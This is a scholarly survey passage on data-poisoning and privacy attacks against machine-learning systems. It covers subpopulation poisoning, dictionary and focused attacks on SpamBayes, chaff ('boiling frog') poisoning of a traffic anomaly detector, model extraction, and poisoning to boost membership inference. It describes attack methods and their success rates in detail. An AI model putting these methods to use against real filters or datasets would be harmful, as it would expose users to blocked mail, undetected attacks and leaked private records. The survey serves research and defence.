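The new terms don't resolve the older ambiguities. Biggio and Roli define an indiscriminate attack as one that aims to have "any sample" misclassified, which could mean one sample or as many as possible. They add in brackets that the attacker does this to target "any system user or protected service", so the definition still mixes inputs with people. Their survey also keeps some of the older vocabulary. It reprints a diagram of error-specific and error-generic attacks whose two panels are still labelled "Targeted evasion" and "Indiscriminate evasion".

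### Attacks on a subpopulation

*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that most research on poisoning has dealt with either indiscriminate attacks or attacks that target specific inputs. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied attacks that fall between the two. Their attacker wants a model to fail on one kind of input, such as pictures of a certain type of car, and to work normally on everything else.

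The attacker picks the group with a filter function $F$, which equals 1 for inputs in the group and 0 for the rest. If $f$ is the model trained on clean data and $f_p$ the model trained on poisoned data, the damage to the target group is

$$\Pr[f_p(x) \neq y \mid F(x) = 1] - \Pr[f(x) \neq y \mid F(x) = 1]$$

This is the rise in the group's error rate. Collateral damage is the same difference for inputs with $F(x) = 0$, and the attacker wants it close to zero. The attack is targeted if $F$ selects a single input, and is what Jagielski and colleagues call an availability attack if $F$ selects every input. The filter function thus defines the spectrum precisely, at least for attackers who want many errors. The spectrum doesn't include an attacker who needs only one error anywhere in a large group.

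The definition counts any wrong label as damage, so the attack is error-generic. Jagielski and colleagues note that it is easy to modify for an attacker who wants the group to get a particular label.

In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, the attacker can add examples to the training data but cannot see or change what is already there. The attacker also cannot alter inputs after training, as someone using a backdoor trigger would, but has a separate dataset of the same kind as the training data. The basic attack takes examples of the chosen group from this dataset, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training data. The poisoning rate is relative to the size of the group, so a rate of 1 means one poisoned example for every genuine member.

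They chose the groups in two ways. In the first, the attacker uses known attributes, such as race and age. In the second, the attacker trains a model on the separate dataset and uses a clustering algorithm to divide the examples into 100 groups based on the model's internal representations. The table gives results for the second method at a poisoning rate of 1, averaged over the five groups with the most damage.

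| Task | Accuracy without attack | Average group size | Rise in group's error rate (points) | Collateral damage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in small images (CIFAR-10) | 86.3% | 181 | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| Classifying faces by gender (UTKFace) | 96.3% | 38 | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| Predicting income from personal details (UCI Adult) | 83.7% | 45 | 34.3 | 1.4 |
| Judging whether film reviews are positive (IMDB) | 91.3% | 136 | 12.9 | 0.5 |

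Jagielski and colleagues report that 126 poisoned examples, equal to about 0.5% of the 25,000 CIFAR-10 training images, led to an error rate of 74% in the worst-hit group of images. The damage is easy to miss in a routine test. If a group makes up 1% of inputs and suffers the average damage for CIFAR-10, overall accuracy falls by only about 1.9 percentage points, and most of that loss comes from errors on inputs outside the group.

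These results are for the worst-hit groups, however, and accuracy fell much less in others. Even with two poisoned examples per genuine one, accuracy did not fall to zero in any group. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* found that groups in the UCI Adult data still differed widely in vulnerability under stronger attacks. An attacker who can choose among 100 groups can look for a weak one, so both "any one" and "many" apply, because any vulnerable group will do but the model must misclassify many of its members.

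An attacker who targets a particular group has less freedom. On the face data, with a smaller trained component and a poisoning rate of 2, the five worst-hit groups defined by race and age lost an average of 19.2 points of accuracy, compared with 33.5 for the five worst-hit clusters. Some of that gap probably reflects how neatly the clusters divide the data as the model represents it, and not only the attacker's freedom of choice. Attacks on groups defined by attributes can still do serious harm. In the income data, accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%.

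Another experiment by Jagielski and colleagues shows that the number of targets is a poor measure of how narrow an attack is. They tested Witches' Brew, an existing method for poisoning a model against a fixed list of inputs, on lists of 30 images. Some lists were random selections from one class, and others came from a single cluster within a class. With 500 poisoned examples, the attack caused errors on 7.2% of the random targets and 13.4% of the clustered ones. The clustered targets were easier to attack, presumably because a change that affects one image tends to affect similar ones.

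A subpopulation attack, which targets a group of inputs, can affect inputs the attacker has never seen. Jagielski and colleagues measured damage on new members of the group, whereas a conventional targeted attack only has to work on inputs chosen in advance. *Fragile Giants* (2024) makes the same distinction, describing the target of a subpopulation attack as a distribution rather than a set of isolated points.

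Jagielski and colleagues also proved that if a learner decides how to label each group using only the data from that group, an attacker needs at most $n/k$ poisoned examples to make it more likely than not to return a different model, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $k$ is the number of groups. With 50,000 examples and 100 groups, that is 500 poisoned examples. The bound holds because at least one group must have $n/k$ members or fewer, and the attacker only has to match the evidence in that group. The theorem covers purely automatic defenses, and Jagielski and colleagues suggest that people could overcome this limit by carefully labelling a diverse set of test data, though this would take a lot of work.

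Defenses built for broad attacks gave mixed results. TRIM, which repeatedly removes the training examples the model fits worst, eliminated a 48-point rise in one group's error rate on the face data at a poisoning rate of 2. In another group, the rise was 24 points without TRIM and 26 with it.

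## Early experiments on spam filters and intrusion detectors

In 2008, more than a decade before the work on subpopulations, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley found that a defense can stop an indiscriminate attack but miss a targeted one. Their paper, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, describes two attacks on SpamBayes that add messages to its training data. One aims to block legitimate mail in general, and the other aims to block a single chosen email. Both are availability attacks by the 2010 definition and work in the same way, so comparing them comes close to a controlled test of the specificity axis. The results depend on how SpamBayes uses the words in a message to classify it.

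### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes records whether a token appears in a message, but not where or how often. Let $N_S$ and $N_H$ be the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and let $n_S$ and $n_H$ be the numbers of each that contain a given token. As Nelson sets out in his thesis, the token's raw score is

$$P = \frac{N_H\, n_S}{N_H\, n_S + N_S\, n_H}$$

A token scores 0.5 if it appears in the same proportion of spam messages as legitimate ones, and 1 if it appears only in spam.

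Raw scores can be extreme on very little evidence, since a word seen once, in a spam, already scores 1. SpamBayes therefore pulls every score toward 0.5, and pulls hardest on rare tokens. With the default settings, a token seen in $n = n_S + n_H$ messages gets the smoothed score

$$q = \frac{0.5 + nP}{1 + n}$$

so the word seen once drops from 1 to 0.75. Smoothing also closes a loophole. The final verdict depends on products of token scores, and without smoothing a single word with a score of 0 could carry any spam into the inbox.

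To judge a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its tokens, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them with Fisher's method, a standard way to pool the results of independent tests. For $k$ tokens, it computes

$$S = 1 - F_{2k}\left(-2\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln q_i\right)$$

where $F_{2k}$ is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom. The sum grows when many scores are low, which pushes $S$ toward 0. A second quantity, $H$, is the same expression with $1 - q_i$ in place of $q_i$, and it falls toward 0 when many scores are high. The message's overall score is

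$$I = \frac{S + 1 - H}{2}$$

By default, SpamBayes labels the message ham if $I$ is at most 0.15, spam if $I$ is above 0.9, and unsure in between.

Take a token that has appeared in 10 of 5,000 legitimate messages and in none of 5,000 spam messages. Its raw score is 0, and its smoothed score is about 0.05. An attacker now sends 100 messages containing the token, and the user correctly marks them as spam. The raw score becomes

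$$P = \frac{5{,}000 \times 100}{5{,}000 \times 100 + 5{,}100 \times 10} \approx 0.91$$

and the smoothed score is about 0.90. Ten attack messages would have been enough to bring the raw score to about 0.5, cancelling the ten legitimate ones.

The score of a common word is much harder to change. If a word has appeared in 2,500 legitimate messages and 1,500 spams, the same 100 attack messages raise its score only from 0.375 to 0.386. They raise the score of a word the filter has never seen from 0.5, where SpamBayes ignores it, to above 0.99. The attack changes the scores of rare words most, but those words are less likely to appear in the mail the attacker wants to block.

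Suppose a legitimate email contains 20 tokens like the first one, each with a smoothed score of about 0.05. Its overall score is practically 0, so SpamBayes labels it ham. If the attack messages contain 10 of the 20 tokens, the email's score rises to about 0.4 and the label changes to unsure. If they contain all 20, the score is close to 1 and the label changes to spam.

### The dictionary attack

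The attacker in these experiments writes the body of each attack message but can't choose its headers, and the user always trains the filter on the message as spam. The assumption about training is modest, because the messages are unsolicited mail from strangers. Careful labelling doesn't prevent the attack, because spam is the correct label for these messages.

Both attacks come out of one calculation. The attacker has some idea of the next legitimate email $x$, expressed as a probability $p$ for each token, and chooses the attack message $a$ to maximise the expected score of that email after retraining:

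$$\max_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[I_a(x)\right]$$

Adding a token to the attack does not change the other tokens' scores, and a higher token score almost always means a higher message score. The attacker can therefore consider each token separately and include every one that might appear in the mail to be blocked. An attacker who knows nothing about the user's mail gives all tokens the same probability and should include them all. An attacker who knows exactly which email to block needs only the tokens in that email. The first case leads to what Nelson and his colleagues call the dictionary attack, and the second to what they call the focused attack.

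No real message can hold every possible token, so Nelson simulated this "optimal" version and compared it with two practical ones. One used the 98,568 words of the Aspell English dictionary, and the other used the 90,000 most frequent tokens in a collection of postings to Usenet, an old discussion network. The user's mail came from a public corpus of 92,189 emails based on mail from the energy company Enron. The table gives the results for inboxes of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam, when attack messages make up 1% of the training data.

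| Attack | Legitimate mail labelled ham | Labelled unsure | Labelled spam | Spam labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 80% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| Usenet dictionary | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Optimal (every token) | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

About ten messages were enough to do this. The Usenet list, though slightly shorter than the English dictionary, did more damage because it includes the slang and misspellings that people use in email.

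SpamBayes also caught more spam under every version of the attack, as in the invented example of 1,000 messages. The attack therefore doesn't fit a strict reading of the 2006 definition of availability, which requires an attack to cause both false positives and false negatives.

The damage depends on how users treat mail labelled unsure. The Aspell attack hides 12% of legitimate messages from users who read their unsure mail along with their inbox, and about a third from users who don't. Nelson argues that labelling a real email unsure is nearly as bad for the user as labelling it spam, because the user then has to search the unsure mail for it. Barreno and colleagues go further, arguing that a false positive rate of even 10% makes a spam filter unusable. That is a reasonable guess about users, but the experiments measured how the filter labelled messages, not whether anyone switched it off.

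The practical attacks, Usenet and Aspell, did less harm in larger inboxes. Nelson found that, with 10,000 training messages and 101 attack messages, SpamBayes mislabelled 96% of legitimate mail under the optimal attack, 37% under the Usenet attack and 18% under the Aspell attack, counting unsure as an error. The corresponding figures for small inboxes are about 95%, 53% and 34%. A shorter Usenet list of 25,000 tokens caused 19% of legitimate mail to be mislabelled in the larger inboxes. A filter trained on more mail has probably learned more of the names and private vocabulary that no dictionary contains, and those tokens lower a message's spam score.

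The attack is also larger than the figure of 1% suggests, because each message contains an entire dictionary. When attack messages made up 2% of the 10,000-message inbox, the Aspell attack contained seven times as many tokens as all the user's earlier mail, and the attack using the short Usenet list contained 1.8 times as many. A filter could refuse to train on very long messages, since fewer than 1% of the legitimate emails in the corpus exceeded 5,000 tokens. Nelson doubts that this would help for long, because an attacker can spread the dictionary over more and shorter messages. He also points out that the corpus had lost many of its attachments, so real mail may be longer.

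### The focused attack

In the focused attack, the attacker wants the spam filter to block one particular email. For example, a company might know that a rival is about to send a bid and guess that the bid will mention certain products, employees and competitors. The company then puts those words in messages that the user will mark as spam.

The experiments represented the attacker's knowledge as the share of the target's tokens that the attacker guesses correctly. The results in the next table are averages over 35 attacks, again on inboxes of about 1,000 messages with 1% contamination.

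| Share of tokens guessed | Target labelled ham | Labelled unsure | Labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0.0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 14% | 86% |

The unsure label matters even more here. An attacker who guesses 30% of the email's tokens succeeds 70% of the time if an unsure verdict is enough, but only about 5% of the time if the email has to land in the spam folder. If the email is a bid with a deadline, delaying it for a day or two among the unsure mail might be enough. An attacker who guesses half the tokens usually gets an unsure verdict rather than a spam verdict, much as in the 20-token example.

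In inboxes of 10,000 messages, an attacker who knew half the target email's tokens and sent 101 messages got the target labelled spam or unsure more than 90% of the time. Nelson had tightened the test since the 2008 paper by fixing the share of tokens the attacker knew, which had varied by chance from email to email, and by using only targets with more than 100 tokens. The attack worked better than in the earlier experiment.

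The focused attack slightly lowers the spam scores of words the attacker failed to guess, because each attack message adds to the total count of spam but not to the count of spam containing those words. This works against the attack, but the scores of the guessed words rise by much more, so a partial guess is usually enough.

### Why the narrow attack is harder to see

A defense called Reject On Negative Impact measures how visible each attack is. Before training on a new message, the defender trains one small filter without it and another with it, then tests both on messages with known labels. If the new message makes the results significantly worse, the defender leaves it out. In the experiments, each small filter was trained on 100 messages and tested on another 100, and the defender averaged the results over three such pairs. Results counted as significantly worse if the change was more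 than three standard deviations below the median change that ordinary messages cause.

The test removed every dictionary message, whichever dictionary the attacker used. These messages caused a drop in accuracy more than five standard deviations from the median. The test removed only 7% of focused messages when the attacker had guessed 10% of the target's tokens, and 25% when the attacker had guessed them all. It also removed about 3% of ordinary mail.

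Barreno and colleagues explain that a dictionary message changes the scores of words that occur in almost all mail, so the harm shows up in any sample of it, whereas a focused message changes the scores of words in one future email, and the quiz may contain nothing similar. The small size of the filters probably sharpens the contrast. Adding one message to 100 already contaminates about 1% of the training set, the level at which the Aspell attack made a full-sized filter lose about a third of its legitimate mail. Testing a single dictionary message therefore shows the defender the effect of the whole attack on a small scale.

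The same explanation accounts for the rise from 7% to 25%. The more of the target's words the attacker includes, the more the attack message overlaps with other legitimate mail, and the more likely it is to harm the classification of a message in the quiz. A better-informed attacker is therefore somewhat easier to catch, though still better off. When the attacker guessed every token, the defense raised the share of targets labelled ham only from zero to 21%. When the attacker guessed 50% of the tokens, the share rose from 5.8% to 19%.

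Judging by those figures, the test may tend to catch either all the messages aimed at a given target or none of them. If it had removed a quarter of the messages in every attack, the filter would probably still have misclassified most of the targets. Some target emails presumably resembled the user's other mail closely enough for the damage to show up in the quiz. A defender could in principle add messages similar to the target to the quiz, but would have to guess the target in advance.

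People who worked on spam filters noticed the difference between targeted and indiscriminate attacks at once. In *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, Van Gasse (2008) quotes Justin Mason, who thought the defense might be worth adding against "the less targeted form of the issue". Van Gasse replied that he already did something similar intuitively when he trained his filter by hand.

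### An integrity attack on the same filter

The dictionary and focused attacks both rely on the user marking attack messages as spam. Nelson also tried the reverse, in which the user trains the filter on the attacker's messages, which he calls "pseudospam", as legitimate mail. Each one has the headers typical of a certain spammer's mail and the body of an ordinary email. A user who sees no advertising in it may not bother to mark it as spam, and SpamBayes then learns that those headers indicate legitimate mail.

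Before the attack, SpamBayes failed to label about 10% of the spammer's messages as spam. With pseudospam at 1% of the training data, it failed on more than 80%. Other spam and legitimate mail were hardly affected, because they don't usually share the spammer's headers. Nelson classifies this as a targeted integrity attack. The target is in effect a sender, since any later message with the right headers is more likely to get past the filter.

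The pseudospam attack works like the focused attack, in which the attacker also uses training messages to shift the scores of chosen tokens. In this filter, the label that the user gives those messages determines whether the scores go down and let spam in, which is an integrity attack, or go up and keep real mail out, which is an availability attack. Nelson concedes that the case for pseudospam as a realistic attack is weaker, because it needs users to mislabel messages, while the other two attacks work on users who label everything correctly.

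He also tested what happens if users do spot the pseudospam and mark it as spam. The filter then failed on slightly more ordinary spam, up to nearly 15% as the number of attack messages grew. A likely cause is the side effect of the focused attack, in which spam that contains none of the usual spam words dilutes the evidence those words provide.

### Polygraph and Autograph

Polygraph, a research system that learned to recognise malicious programs, was the target of two attacks, and the structure of the learner determined the kind of harm each one did. The "red herring" attack was an integrity attack on the learner that requires every feature in its signature. The "correlated outlier" attack was an availability attack on the learner that weighs features separately, and it closely resembles the dictionary attack on SpamBayes. A red herring wouldn't work in the same way on this second learner,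 because the other evidence would still count against the malicious program.

Barreno and colleagues list both attacks as available to targeted and indiscriminate attackers. As with the theorem of Kearns and Li, the method lets the attacker choose how broad the attack is, but gives less choice of goal. An attacker who wants to block traffic gains little from a learner that requires every feature to be present, because each added feature makes its signature narrower.

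The attack on Autograph, a system that writes rules to block worms, is called an "allergy attack", after the immune system's reaction to harmless substances. Autograph needs no user to label its training data. It treats all traffic from any machine that scans the network as malicious, including an attacker's imitations of ordinary requests. SpamBayes's users labeled the attack messages correctly, and in a sense Autograph does too, since the machine is hostile. The error is in the assumption that everything a hostile machine sends must look different from legitimate traffic.

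### Gradual poisoning of a traffic detector

The experiments on the Abilene backbone network tested an integrity attack on a detector that learns from unlabeled data and flags unusual traffic volumes. The attacker plans to flood a victim with traffic and wants the flood to cross the network undetected. The network has 144 flows, each from one entry point to one exit point, and the flood would travel along the one that leads to the victim.

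The detector's model of normal traffic uses four principal components. From each new set of measurements, it subtracts the average and whatever lies along those four directions. If $r$ is the remainder, the detector raises an alarm when

$$\lVert r \rVert^2 > Q$$

for a threshold $Q$ set from the training data. A flood on a flow that normally varies little leaves a large remainder. The attacker's remedy is to make the flow vary a lot during training, by sending bursts of useless traffic, or "chaff", along it. One of the four directions then tilts toward the flow, and the detector treats surges there as normal. Suppose it raises an alarm when the remainder exceeds 10 units, and at first every unit of flood traffic adds one unit to the remainder. If the tilt halves that contribution, the attacker can send a flood of 20 units without setting off the alarm.

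Sending chaff at a steady rate would raise the flow's average without making it vary more. A cleverer attacker watches the link where the traffic enters the network and adds chaff only when the link is already busy:

$$a(t) = \left(\max\{0,\; x(t) - \alpha\}\right)^{\theta}$$

Here $x(t)$ is the current traffic on the link, $\alpha$ is usually its average, and $\theta$ sets the strength of the attack. Nelson compared this attacker with one who sends chaff at random and one who knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic. No real attacker could know that much, but the case shows roughly the worst that chaff can do.

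He trained the detector on a week of traffic from August 2004 and tested it on the next, simulating a flood on every flow in every five-minute window. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. When chaff raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, the detector missed 28% of floods from the attacker who watched one link and 38% from the all-knowing attacker. With about 30% chaff, the all-knowing attacker escaped detection about 90% of the time, though Nelson thinks an operator would probably notice so much extra traffic.

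In what the researchers call a "boiling frog" attack, the attacker starts with a little chaff and sends more each week. The detector discards anything it has flagged before it retrains, but each week's poisoned model accepts most of the slightly larger amount sent the next week. When average traffic on the attacked links grew by 5% a week, the detector missed half the floods after three weeks, and at 15% a week it missed more than 70%. On the slower schedules, it rejected only about 5% of the chaff.

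Nelson contrasts the 5% schedule with the single-week attack, which needed an immediate rise of about 18% to reach the same miss rate. Three weeks at 5% compound to nearly 16%, so the total increase in traffic is only slightly smaller, but the gradual attack has the advantage that no single week stands out. The single-week experiment used real Abilene traffic, which changed so much from week to week that the detector often performed poorly even without an attack. Nelson therefore simulated stable traffic for the longer experiment. He regards this as the fairer test because stable traffic is the easiest case for the detector.

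Huang and colleagues call the attack on this detector targeted, with a particular flow as the target. Even before poisoning, the detector gave poor protection to two of the 144 flows, those between Chicago and Los Angeles, because they varied so much in ordinary use that the model treated their variation as normal. An attacker willing to flood any flow could have used one of those two, but an attacker who wants to flood a particular flow elsewhere has to create the same weakness there by poisoning the detector.

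The poisoning also reduced the detector's false alarms, because the model accepted more traffic as normal. Similarly, SpamBayes caught more spam under the dictionary attack. With 20% chaff, the detector performed close to random guessing at every threshold, though an operator who judged it by the number of false alarms might have thought it was working well.

Part of this weakness seems to have come from the detector's method rather than from learning in general. Nelson replaced the detector's measure of variation with one based on medians, which a few extreme values can't distort. The new detector performed almost as well on clean traffic and missed roughly half as many floods under poisoning. When the attacker increased the chaff by 5% or 15% a week, the attack's success peaked after a few weeks and then declined, as the detector rejected more and more of the chaff. The all-knowing attacker's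 chaff, which had done the most damage to the original detector, was the least effective against the new one, because the attacker had designed it around the old measure of variation.

### From small filters to larger systems

The SpamBayes results should carry over to some other filters of the period. Nelson notes that BogoFilter, the mail program Thunderbird and the learning part of SpamAssassin used the same algorithm and differed mainly in how they split messages into tokens. SpamAssassin also had hand-written rules that an attacker couldn't retrain, so an attack might have damaged it less.

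It's less clear whether anyone used these attacks outside experiments. Nelson reproduces several messages that his colleagues received between 2006 and 2010, which were full of rare words and advertised nothing, and considers them possible poisoning attempts. He adds that there were too few to affect a large commercial service. One per cent of a personal inbox of 10,000 messages is 100 emails, which anyone can send, but for a provider that trains a shared filter on a billion messages, it would be ten million.

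The intrusion experiments were also artificial in some ways. Every simulated flood was the same size, whatever the normal traffic on the flow, and Nelson chose the test weeks on which the unpoisoned detector had done best, to give it a fair chance. Those weeks make the comparison between clean and poisoned training clearer, but an operator can't use the results to estimate how many floods the detector would miss in an ordinary week.

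The experiments also couldn't distinguish error-specific attacks from error-generic ones, because they involved only two underlying classes. All of the experiments tested training-time attacks, so they left half of the classification untested.

These results are hard to generalise mainly because the learners were so simple. SpamBayes scores each token separately, and adding one token to an attack doesn't affect the scores of the others, so an attacker can work out the best attack one word at a time. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) describes earlier poisoning research as limited to "simple anomaly detection methods", which omits the attacks on SpamBayes but is fair about the scale of the work. In a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes, one added example can shift the boundary for many other inputs. The same is true of neural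 networks, so later researchers had to find other ways to cause a narrow error without affecting the model's other outputs.

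## Privacy as a third goal

The experiments on SpamBayes and the Abilene detector measured mistakes, such as mail in the wrong folder or an undetected flood. An attacker may instead want information from a learning system, and the Berkeley researchers took five years to add this goal to the security violation axis. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues mentioned that an attack might make a learner "report information about its internal state", but their grid of attacks had no column for it. They discussed probing as a step towards another goal, since an attacker who gets replies such as "Request denied" can work out which inputs a detector accepts, then send one of those.

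The classification in Barreno and colleagues' 2010 article had only two violations, integrity and availability, but the article also gave two reasons why an attacker might want to know a learner's internal state. One is to attack the learner more effectively later. The other is to extract personal information, since the way a spam filter treats certain keywords may reveal what a user's mail is about or who sends it. Barreno and colleagues suggested measuring the leak in bits, but noted that a nine-digit social security number and a nine-digit postal code both hold about 30 bits, yet exposing the first does far more damage. They left open the problem of developing a "theory of information for security" that would put a value on leaked information.

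In 2011, Huang and colleagues added privacy as a third goal, alongside integrity and availability. They defined a privacy attack as one in which the attacker obtains information from the learner, compromising "the secrecy or privacy of the system's users". They called privacy violations "qualitatively different" from the other two and discussed them in a separate section.

### A harm without an error

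A privacy attack succeeds when the attacker learns something confidential, even if the filter labels every message correctly. Suppose an attacker can read the token scores in someone's copy of SpamBayes. A word that has never appeared in the filter's training email scores 0.5, and a word that has appeared once, in a legitimate email, scores 0.25. If the code name of an unannounced merger scores 0.25, the attacker learns that the user has received mail about the merger.

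The 2010 cost function can't represent this harm because it depends on the filter's labels, which are the same whether or not anyone has read the scores. The 2011 version of the game has the same limitation. To measure a loss of privacy, we need to compare what an attacker can infer when a person's data is in the training set to what the attacker could have inferred if it weren't.

### Differential privacy

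Huang and colleagues adopted a measure of this kind, differential privacy, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork had introduced a few years earlier. It applies to a mechanism $M$, a randomised procedure that releases some result computed from a database. Two databases are neighbours if they differ in one row, such as one person's record. The mechanism is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for all neighbours $D_1$ and $D_2$ and every possible response $t$,

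$$\log \frac{\Pr(M(D_1) = t)}{\Pr(M(D_2) = t)} \leq \varepsilon$$

The databases are fixed, and the probabilities come from the mechanism's randomness. If $\varepsilon$ is small, changing one person's row barely changes the probability of any response, so the response reveals little about that row, even to someone who knows all the other rows.

Take a database of 100 values between 0 and 1, and a mechanism that releases their average. Changing one value can move the average by at most 1/100, or 0.01, which is called the sensitivity. The mechanism adds noise from a Laplace distribution, a sharp peak at zero with tails that fall off exponentially, and sets its scale to $b = 0.01/\varepsilon$. If the true averages of two neighbouring databases are $m_1$ and $m_2$, the ratio of the probability densities at any response $t$ is

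$$\exp\left(\frac{|t - m_2| - |t - m_1|}{b}\right) \leq \exp\left(\frac{0.01}{b}\right) = e^{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, any response is at most about 10.5% more likely under one database than under its neighbour. The response is less accurate, because the noise now has a scale of 0.1, and a true average of 0.50 could easily come out as 0.42 or 0.61. Larger databases need less noise for the same $\varepsilon$. With 10,000 values, the sensitivity is 0.0001 and the noise has a scale of only 0.001.

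The response can also be a trained model. Some of the researchers had made a support vector machine meet the definition by adding Laplace noise to its weights before releasing it. They had also hoped that randomness would help against integrity and availability attacks, but knew of few positive results.

Protecting privacy requires some noise. Huang and colleagues cite a theorem by Dinur and Nissim about a database of $n$ bits that answers questions of the form "how many of these rows are 1?". If the errors in its answers grow more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$, an attacker can reconstruct almost the whole database.

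Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have since deployed differential privacy, according to NIST, though a lack of standards makes it harder to use well. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) helps organisations judge claims that vendors might make, such as that their software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone.

### What repeated queries reveal

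To show how strong the guarantee is, Huang and colleagues describe a brute-force attack. The attacker knows how the mechanism works, knows every row except the last and has unlimited computing power. The attack has three steps:

1. For each value the last row might have, simulate the mechanism on the resulting database and record the distribution of its responses.
2. Query the real mechanism repeatedly to estimate the actual distribution.
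3. Choose the value whose simulated distribution is closest to the estimate.

They say this fails with high probability if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, because the sampling error in the second step exceeds the differences between the simulated distributions. More broadly, they claim that the attacker learns nothing further about the last row if the number of responses is "sublinear" in $n$, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of rows.

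That claim needs a condition on $\varepsilon$, because the definition limits what a single response can reveal. If the mechanism draws fresh noise each time, the log ratios of independent responses add up, so $k$ responses can have a combined log ratio as high as $k\varepsilon$. For 100 responses at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit on the probability ratio rises from 1.105 to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. This is the worst case, and the evidence usually builds up more slowly.

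The noisy average shows how quickly. Suppose the attacker wants to know whether the last of $n$ values is 0 or 1. The two possible averages are $1/n$ apart, and the mean of $k$ responses has a standard error of

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{n\,\varepsilon\sqrt{k}}$$

This error falls to a quarter of the gap after $k = 32/\varepsilon^2$ queries, regardless of the size of the database. An attacker who then picks the nearer average is right about 98% of the time. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the attack takes about 3,200 queries, which is 0.3% of the number of rows in a database of a million.

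The claim about sublinear queries is therefore false if $\varepsilon$ stays fixed as the database grows. It can hold for this mechanism if $\varepsilon$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so "sufficiently small" in Huang and colleagues' discussion of the attack has to mean small relative to the size of the database. Designers can also limit the total by refusing further queries after a certain number, or by storing the first noisy answer and repeating it.

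Huang and colleagues say the same protection holds against a training-time attack, in which the attacker knows the other $n - 1$ rows and can also alter them. It holds because the definition covers every pair of neighbouring databases, including those an attacker has tampered with. Most learners had no such guarantee, and the paper reported no experiment on how much an attacker could gain by tampering with those learners' training data.

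### The model as a secret

The 2011 definition is about protecting the system's users, and the explanation below it refers to "confidential information used in the learning process". Neither covers the learned model itself. In model extraction, an attacker sends inputs to a model and uses its answers to build a copy. If the model returns a plain linear score $w \cdot x + b$ for inputs with $d$ features, $d + 1$ queries are enough to copy it. The model returns $b$ for an input of all zeros, and $b$ plus one of the weights for an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. For a more complicated model, the attacker can train a substitute on the answers.

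*A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) gives two reasons to protect a model. It may be valuable intellectual property, and a copy helps an attacker prepare other attacks. Different models tend to make many of the same mistakes, so an input that misleads the copy will often mislead the original.

If a company trains its model entirely on public data, copying the model exposes no user's secrets and causes no misclassification, so the theft fits no class in the 2011 scheme. Huang and colleagues discuss methods for reverse engineering a classifier, but they treat them as integrity attacks because the attacker in those studies wants to get spam or an intrusion past the filter. They add that the attacker can often do this without fully reconstructing the classifier. A thief who wants to sell the copy has a different goal. The confidentiality category in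 the 2016 survey by Papernot and others would cover this theft.

Differential privacy doesn't fill this gap either. The private support vector machine publishes its noisy weights, so anyone can obtain the model, but the privacy guarantee for the people in the training data still holds.

### Poisoning that increases leakage

Huang and colleagues classified privacy attacks by influence, describing both test-time and training-time attacks, but not by specificity, which separates targeted attacks from indiscriminate ones. Their definition of a targeted attack would have been hard to apply to privacy, because it refers to degrading the classifier's performance on a particular input. A privacy attack needs a different kind of target, such as the person or record the attacker wants to know about.

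*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) tests both targeted attacks, against one chosen record, and indiscriminate attacks, against everyone's. The attacker adds data to the training set once and afterwards can only query the finished model. In most of the experiments, the goal is membership inference, or working out whether a given record was in the training data. If the data come from a medical trial, membership alone may reveal a diagnosis.

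The attacker needs the original record's presence to make a visible difference to the model's output. Adding correct copies of the target doesn't help, because the model will then be confident about the record whether or not the original was there. Consider a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by a majority vote among the $k$ closest training examples. With $k = 5$, the attacker adds four copies of the target, two with the correct label and two with the same wrong one, and a fifth, slightly altered example that also has the wrong label. If the original is in the training data, it votes with the four exact copies and the correct label wins by three votes to two. If it isn't, the altered example takes its place and the wrong label wins. The attacker can therefore infer membership with certainty from the label the classifier gives the target.

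One training example rarely decides a neural network's output so clearly. Tramèr and colleagues added copies of the target to the training data, all with the same wrong label, so that the original, if present, would look like an outlier and have more influence. For one picture of a ship, the unpoisoned model was at least 99.98% confident in the correct label whether or not it had trained on the picture. With 16 mislabelled copies, its confidence ranged from 0.4% to 28.5% if it had trained on the original and never exceeded 2.4% if it hadn't, so a reading above 2.4% showed that the original was in the training data.

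To judge such readings, the attacker trained 128 "shadow" models on similar data, half with the target and half without. The table gives the main results as the percentage of cases the attacker correctly identified while wrongly identifying only 0.1% of the others.

| What the attacker wants to learn | Poisoned data | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one chosen image was in the training data (CIFAR-10) | 8 copies of the image | 7% | 59% |
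| Whether one chosen person is a woman (UCI Adult) | 16 altered records | 1% | 30% |
| Which of another party's images were in the training data (CIFAR-10) | Half the training data | 9% | 16% |
| A six-digit number in a text (WikiText) | 64 passages | 9,018 guesses (median) | 230 guesses (median) |

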